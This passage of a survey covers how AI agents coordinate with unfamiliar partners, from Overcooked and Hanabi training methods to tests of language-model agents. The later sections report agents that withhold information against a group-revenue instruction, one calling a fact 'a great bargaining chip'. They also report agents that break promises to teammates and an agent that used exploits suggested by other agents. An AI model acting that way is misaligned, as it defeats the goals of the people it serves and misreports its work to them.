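where J is the average score of a pair, as before, and α sets the weight on variety. In its basic form, D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how easily an observer could tell from the record of a game which member of the pool had played it. The full version can also count differences over shorter stretches of play, so that partners don't earn the reward for one trivial change in a long game.

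A one-move game shows why it helps to reward variety among training partners. One player picks a row and the other a column, and ten combinations score the full point. Column 1 does so with either of two rows, and every other winning column with only one. Requiring partners to differ from each other while still suiting the same final agent pushes them towards the two rows that score with column 1. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) ran the training 50 times, and the final agents from different runs were fully compatible. Without the reward for variety, agents from different runs did only slightly better than chance. In Hanabi, the researchers started from a pool of other-play agents and raised the final agent's cross-play score from 23.66 to 24.09, a small gain because little room for improvement remained.

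*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward that takes less computation. The method averages the pool's policies into one policy π̄, and for each action *a* in situation *s* a partner receives the game's reward minus α log π̄(*a*|*s*), so actions that the pool rarely takes earn a larger bonus. The final agent then trains most with the partners that are hardest for it to work with.

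This bonus can be the same whether partners differ from one another or each act randomly. If one partner always turns left and another always turns right, their average policy is an even split. The average, and therefore the bonus, is the same if each partner picks a direction by coin toss, although only the first pair has two different conventions.

When paired with people in an online trial across the five kitchens, the maximum-entropy agent scored higher on average than agents trained by self-play, TrajeDi or Fictitious Co-Play, and about as high as people playing with each other. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many people took part. They reused the self-play scores from the 2019 trial, and in their simulations they gave Fictitious Co-Play a pool of ten agents, while its inventors had used 32. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which method is best.

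A varied pool of training partners can still lack preferences that real people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions, and the mixed soups are worth nothing. The agent's training partners had all been learning to maximise the score, so none preferred tomatoes. This is a borderline case of miscoordination because the person doesn't quite share the agent's goal, but real partners often have preferences that the score leaves out.

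### Unseen situations or clashing conventions

Agents trained with varied partners encounter more conventions, but they also encounter more arrangements of the kitchen. A self-play agent may fail with an unfamiliar partner simply because the partner left a plate where the agent had never seen one. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019 and thought it unlikely, and *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested it.

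The researchers trained ten agents per kitchen by self-play. For a second group, they regularly paired the agents with one another, saved every tenth situation that came up, and started later practice games from those situations. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the group could not agree on conventions. The table gives average scores with partners from other runs, and the gap between those scores and self-play scores.

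| Kitchen | Ordinary: other partners | Ordinary: gap | Wider practice: other partners | Wider practice: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 2 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 0 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 118 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 61 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 104 | 140 | 44 |

Two kitchens already had almost no gap, and in Forced Coordination wider practice nearly removed the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination. That weakens the earlier results considerably, because a method can do well in these kitchens without solving the coordination problem it was designed for.

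Their conclusion fits Coordination Ring less well. In that kitchen, where the cooks have to choose a direction, scores with other partners doubled, but 60% of the gap remained. People seem to follow conventions there too. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in a trial with 25 people, 2,349 of the 5,000 situations one agent met were more likely than not to belong to one particular convention. The planning program is another exception. It mispredicted how its partner would act, and unfamiliar positions can't explain its failure because it could calculate a sensible move from any position.

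OvercookedV2 redesigns the game so that wider practice is not enough. Each cook sees only the area nearby. The recipe changes, and sometimes only one cook can see it. In some kitchens, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but pressing it incurs a penalty. As in the pet game, self-play agents avoid the penalty by using a private code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the counter. Other kitchens have no button, and the cooks learn only whether each delivery was correct. No fixed way of playing works with every partner in these kitchens, so the two cooks have to build a code as they play.

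None of the methods tested could do this. In the larger of the two kitchens without a button, self-play agents averaged 194 points with their own partners and −30 with others. Other-play agents scored 175 and −11. Fictitious Co-Play agents did best with unfamiliar partners, at 23, but scored only 95 with their own. Gessler and colleagues point out that their pool was fairly small, and a larger one might have done better.

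### Learning about a teammate during the task

Working out a code with teammates during a task is part of a problem known as ad hoc teamwork. Peter Stone and colleagues set it as a challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), which called for an agent that could work well with teammates it had never met. In zero-shot coordination, the same algorithm trains both agents, as Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues explain in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), whereas teammates in ad hoc teamwork may come from anywhere and need not have been designed to be compatible. The agent can compensate by watching what they do. Reuth Mirsky and colleagues, in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), divide the agent's job into representing what it knows, modelling its teammates, choosing actions and adapting.

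A simple way to model a teammate is to keep a list of possible types and update the probability of each. Suppose an agent in Coordination Ring knows of two types. A "clockwise" teammate steps clockwise 90% of the time, and an "anticlockwise" one does so 20% of the time. At first the agent considers them equally likely, so it expects a clockwise step with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which is little help in choosing a direction. Then the teammate steps clockwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the clockwise type becomes

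(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The agent now expects the next step to be clockwise with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77, so it should go clockwise itself. A second clockwise step would raise the probability of the clockwise type to about 0.95.

One action was very informative here because the agent already had a good list of possible teammate types. If the teammate belongs to neither type, for example if it follows whoever is in front, the agent will still split all its belief between the two wrong types. The calculation also assumes that the teammate's habits are fixed, but people change theirs in response to the agent. Fictitious Co-Play doesn't need an explicit list, because a network with memory can learn during training to recognise what kind of partner it has. However, the network can only learn from the kinds of partner in its training pool.

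### Clones as stand-ins for people

Trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly, so most comparisons use models trained to imitate human play, called clones. Dizdarević and colleagues tried to make such clones a common standard for Hanabi. They trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The clones predicted human moves fairly well but played badly in unfamiliar positions. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% of games for one clone and 18% for the other, and the three-player clones scored zero in more than 65%.

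The researchers therefore trained the clones further by self-play and penalized them for departing from the original clones' choices. The resulting agents, called human proxies, scored zero in less than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than the original clones. They gave hints about as often as people did.

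Other researchers can test an agent against the proxies in 1,000 games, after registering the test in advance. They can train on 3,079 of the human games, but the proxies themselves stay private so that nobody can tune an agent to them. These were the first two-player results:

| Agent | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Agent trained with a clone of the released games | 19.41 |
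| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 |

The proxies averaged 22.76 with copies of themselves. The best agent used no human data, and Fictitious Co-Play, which had done well in the kitchen, scored seven points lower. An agent trained with a clone of the whole collection of recordings scored 22.59, so a shortage of recordings seems to limit that approach, although this agent had the advantage of learning from the same games as the proxies. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored 9.91 over 100 games with a description of the players' conventions in its prompt.

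The choice of human proxy affects the scores a good deal. In the earlier off-belief study, the level 4 agent scored more than four points lower with a different proxy. The proxies also represent a particular group, players on hanab.live, who follow a published set of conventions that the community teaches to newcomers. Members of an ordinary board game club might play quite differently.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) examined which conventions such clones pick up. For each card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compared the average of these probabilities with how often the cards failed. A player who reads extra meaning into hints will fail less often than predicted, and they call the difference the convention gap. A partner who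 simply tends to point out playable cards also produces a gap, so it doesn't measure convention alone.

In human games from hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Most of the remaining difference between people and the level 5 agents came from one kind of move, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. In 193 cases, immediately after a colour hint about one card, people played another card that had received no hints. Based on the literal evidence alone, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The level 5 agents rarely used this human convention, even though they were stronger players, averaging 24.16 points against 18.52 for the people.

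Fukushima and Puphal then trained a clone on 1,700 human games. It kept the most common convention, playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. Its gap on the main version of that move was 59.9 points, slightly above the level 5 agents' 56.8. For colour hints that point to a different card, people had a gap of 61.3 points and the clone had −5.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the clone played its newest card without any hint about it, the play failed 95.5% of the time. A clone of the level 5 agents, trained on a similar amount of data, kept most of those agents' pattern. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that cloning preserves conventions that come up often and loses rare ones.

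The choice of partner may also explain part of the loss. The human clone was too weak to play with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired it with a level 5 agent, which hardly ever uses a hint about one card to point to another. Even a clone that had learned the human convention perfectly would sometimes see a signal that the partner hadn't sent, and its play would fail. The test therefore can't fully distinguish a clone that has forgotten a convention from one that is using it with a partner who doesn't share it.

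Fukushima and Puphal did not test the proxies from the Hanabi challenge, which learned from far more games and had further training. Their own clones copied level 5 play more faithfully when trained on more data, so the proxies may have kept more of the rare conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues regard games between the proxies and real people as the ultimate check, but leave them to future work.

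## Tests and records of language-model agents

The agents in the Hanabi and kitchen experiments learned each game by playing it. A language-model agent, which is a large language model that takes actions, uses tools or sends messages to complete a task, can read the rules and reason about them before its first move. It has also learned many conventions from human writing. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether these advantages are enough to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, using very small games so that it would be easier to see what went wrong.

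### One light, two "natural" codes

The main test is the pet game from the off-belief experiments. Alice can use a light to tell Bob which animal it is, which loses no points, or remove the wall between them, which guarantees a net score of 5. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, or he can decline to guess and take half a point.

If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability *p*, a signal scores 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average. That beats the guaranteed 5 for removing the wall only if *p* is above 0.75. Without an agreed code, *p* is 0.5 and a signal scores 0 on average, so strangers should remove the wall. The prompts told the agents that they would play with separately developed partners and should aim for a high score with them.

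In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better. It considered taking the guaranteed 5, but settled on "light on" to mean a cat, which it took to be the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was for "light on" to mean a dog, and guessed wrong.

Hayler and colleagues also gave several models the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the light as Bob. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time after the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then always turned the light on, as if a copy would know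 the code, but this signal also carried no information.

Other agents each wrote a program that played both roles. These programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with themselves and −0.51 when paired with programs written by other models. Many put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they matched the cat with "on". Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, which matched the cat with "off". Alphabetical order can also cause mismatches across languages, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

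A common background sometimes helps agents coordinate. In a similar game with letters and numbers, programs from five models mostly matched A with 1 and C with 2. They averaged 9.53 points with one another, compared with 8 for the safe option. But wording can create a rival focal point. When one lever had a slightly higher reward and another had a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward.

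### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Newer models are not consistently better at the pet game. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall when playing Alice, at different settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

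More reasoning made a large difference for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, even at high effort. The smaller GPT-5 mini did worse with more reasoning, averaging 3.23 at low effort and 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that the smaller models became more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that their partner would follow it. Extra reasoning can apparently lead a model either to notice that no code exists or to find a more convincing argument for its own code. The results for the newest models come almost entirely from this one game, so they are weak evidence about coordination in general.

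### Shared written principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text to put in every agent's prompt. Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could as well be reversed. It expresses roughly the same idea as other-play in plain English.

With this text, every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in each of the five pet games. Without it, average scores ranged from −1 to 7. When models played nine games with copies of themselves, the text lowered the rate of serious failures in six of the games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

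The principles also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round game, partners can build a code in the early rounds and benefit from it later. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast took the safe option every round, so its average score fell from 95.8 points to 50. This caution prevented failures, but they had occurred in only 4% of its games without the principles. In another game, two players had to cross a bridge that could not hold both for long. With the principles, Grok pairs more often got stuck, each waiting for the other to go first, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%.

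An automated search found a shorter text that worked better for Grok. The shorter text advises agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations. Neither text improved scores in a small version of Hanabi.

### Agents that can send messages

Unlike the agents in these games, those in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) can talk to each other. The benchmark has 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. The features are compatible, but building them usually means editing overlapping code. Each agent works in its own copy and sees only its own assignment, but it can message its partner at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

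Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, with each agent building one of two features, succeeded about 25% of the time. This was roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. The single agent could see both assignments, but the paired agents could have shared theirs through a message channel, and using the channel made no significant difference to their success.

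Messages reduced merge conflicts, in which two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. When agents opened with a plan, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% when they did not. But Khatua and colleagues report that the agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values to use.

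The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% involved other failures, such as unanswered questions. Because the agents worked in separate copies, neither could check the other's claims.

The gap between single agents and pairs remains with newer models. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the tasks as broken and compared results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the rest. A single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair working under enforced rules solved 28, so the model could do the work as a pair when the rules supplied the coordination. The broken tasks cast doubt on the original success rates, but less on the original comparison, since single agents and pairs faced the same tasks.

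### Withholding when help is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information. A public directory listed who held each piece. Sending information was free, the sender kept its own copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that, and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

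To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests and submit finished tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
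|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Agents running on o3 did very well once they no longer had to rely on one another's answers, so they understood how to ask and submit. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the agents withheld information. For o3, the agents' private reasoning supports this conclusion: 39% of entries explicitly mention withholding or bargaining. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

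The result for o3-mini is harder to explain, because it answered about 95% of requests in normal play, yet its score fell by two thirds when software made the requests for it. A fixed habit of withholding would not produce that drop. The automated requests may have changed how the agents behaved, in which case the test partly causes the failure it is supposed to measure. The study also found no correlation between general capability and performance, but with only eight models, it could have missed any correlation that was not very strong.

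Whether withholding counts as miscoordination depends on what the agents were pursuing. If o3 was trying to increase its own revenue despite being told to pursue the group's goal, the failure is closer to conflict. If it wanted the group to succeed but held information back because it expected others to bargain, the problem was mismatched expectations. A bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, but this doesn't show which goal o3 had, because the bonus also gave an agent that cared about total revenue another reason to share. The *CooperBench* failures fit the definition of miscoordination somewhat better, since neither agent gained anything when the merged code failed.

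### Larger teams

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tracked how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main code, and how much each agent worked on files that other agents had also written.

Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often clashed, and the agents abandoned many of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while sharing much of their work.

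Dividing up files is a sensible way to avoid clashes, and successful pairs in *CooperBench* did it too, but it doesn't ensure that the pieces fit together. All the swarms produced bad games, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' poor taste in game design, so the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working led to a better product.

Agents can also interfere with each other by being too alike. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch, or separate line of work, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Similar habits cause problems when agents need to do different things, such as taking different jobs or letting one car go first, though they help when agents need to match, as in the lever game.

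Another of the experiments gives more support to the idea that capability helps. Groups of four agents discussed two options and then had to choose one. Each agent held some facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so having to pool information made even the best groups less accurate.

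### Records of real work

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in more than 1,600 annotated records of language-model teams as poor system design, misalignment between agents or inadequate checking of results. Misalignment between agents, which includes ignoring a teammate's input, is the closest of the three to miscoordination. Teams also fail for the other two reasons, which better coordination would not fix.

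Those records come from test tasks, and there is much less evidence from everyday use. Hayler and colleagues cite a video posted on X in July 2024 of two Waymo driverless cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each apparently trying to let the other through. Du and colleagues mention a report from the company Prime Intellect in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected that its own helper agents had made them. Some better-known incidents involve unwanted coordination instead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes the case of an OpenAI agent that used exploits suggested by other agents. These individual cases don't show how often agents miscoordinate in real use.

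### Protocols and enforced rules

The simplest of several remedies developers already use is to tell agents exactly what to do. Yadav and colleagues added instructions to the prompt telling agents to request what they need, send what others ask for, and submit finished tasks immediately. GPT-5-mini's total rose from 39% of the program's to about 77%, and o3's rose from 17% to about 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already did well, barely changed. The researchers could write such instructions because they knew the best strategy, which developers rarely know for a real job.

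Du and colleagues built a system in which agents write their own rules. After repeated problems, an agent proposes a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. If the team adopts it, the software enforces it. To test whether enforcement matters, the researchers gave rules from earlier projects to new agents on new tasks. The agents' code passed 25.4% of test cases without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The advantage of enforcement over text alone is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

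### Leaders and roles

Human teams often solve coordination problems by putting someone in charge. In the game-building swarms, Anthropic tried assigning roles and naming one agent chief executive, and neither made much difference.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports more success with leaders, although each agent served a different user, so the agents did not strictly share a goal. In one test, agents had to divide a computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving every user achieved 64%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the teams' results at every team size tested.

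In a second test, four agents had to get software fixes merged before a deadline but did not have time for all of them. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value. That rose to 97% when the agents had a leader, knew the order of priority and heard at the start which fix to drop. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader. Most of the gain seems to have come from sharing an order of priority, and a leader is one way to provide one. The chief executive in the game-building swarms could hand out assignments but had no such ready-made ranking, which may be why the title made little difference.

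Leaders did not help when the problem was timing. In a third test, agents placed group orders or bookings, and one user had a special request. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before reading it. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, letting only a leader check out saved 47% of the requests, about the same as rerunning the cases unchanged. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages saved 73%.

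### Standards for connecting agents

Developers have also begun to standardise how agents connect to tools and to each other. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different developers describe their abilities, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Both are now open standards under the Linux Foundation.

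These standards help agents find each other and ensure that messages arrive in a form the recipient can process. They do not specify which plan agents should follow, who should go first or what to do when two plans clash. The agents in the computing-budget test used a Model Context Protocol tool to manage their jobs, but their teams still performed far worse than a single agent. *Agents of Chaos* reports that a US government standards initiative announced in February 2026 prioritises agents' identity, authorisation and security, which are largely separate from choosing a common plan.

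A standard connection can still be a useful place to put a coordination rule. Paliskara and colleagues built their checkout block into the Model Context Protocol server that handled the orders, so it applied to every agent whether or not they had agreed on anything.
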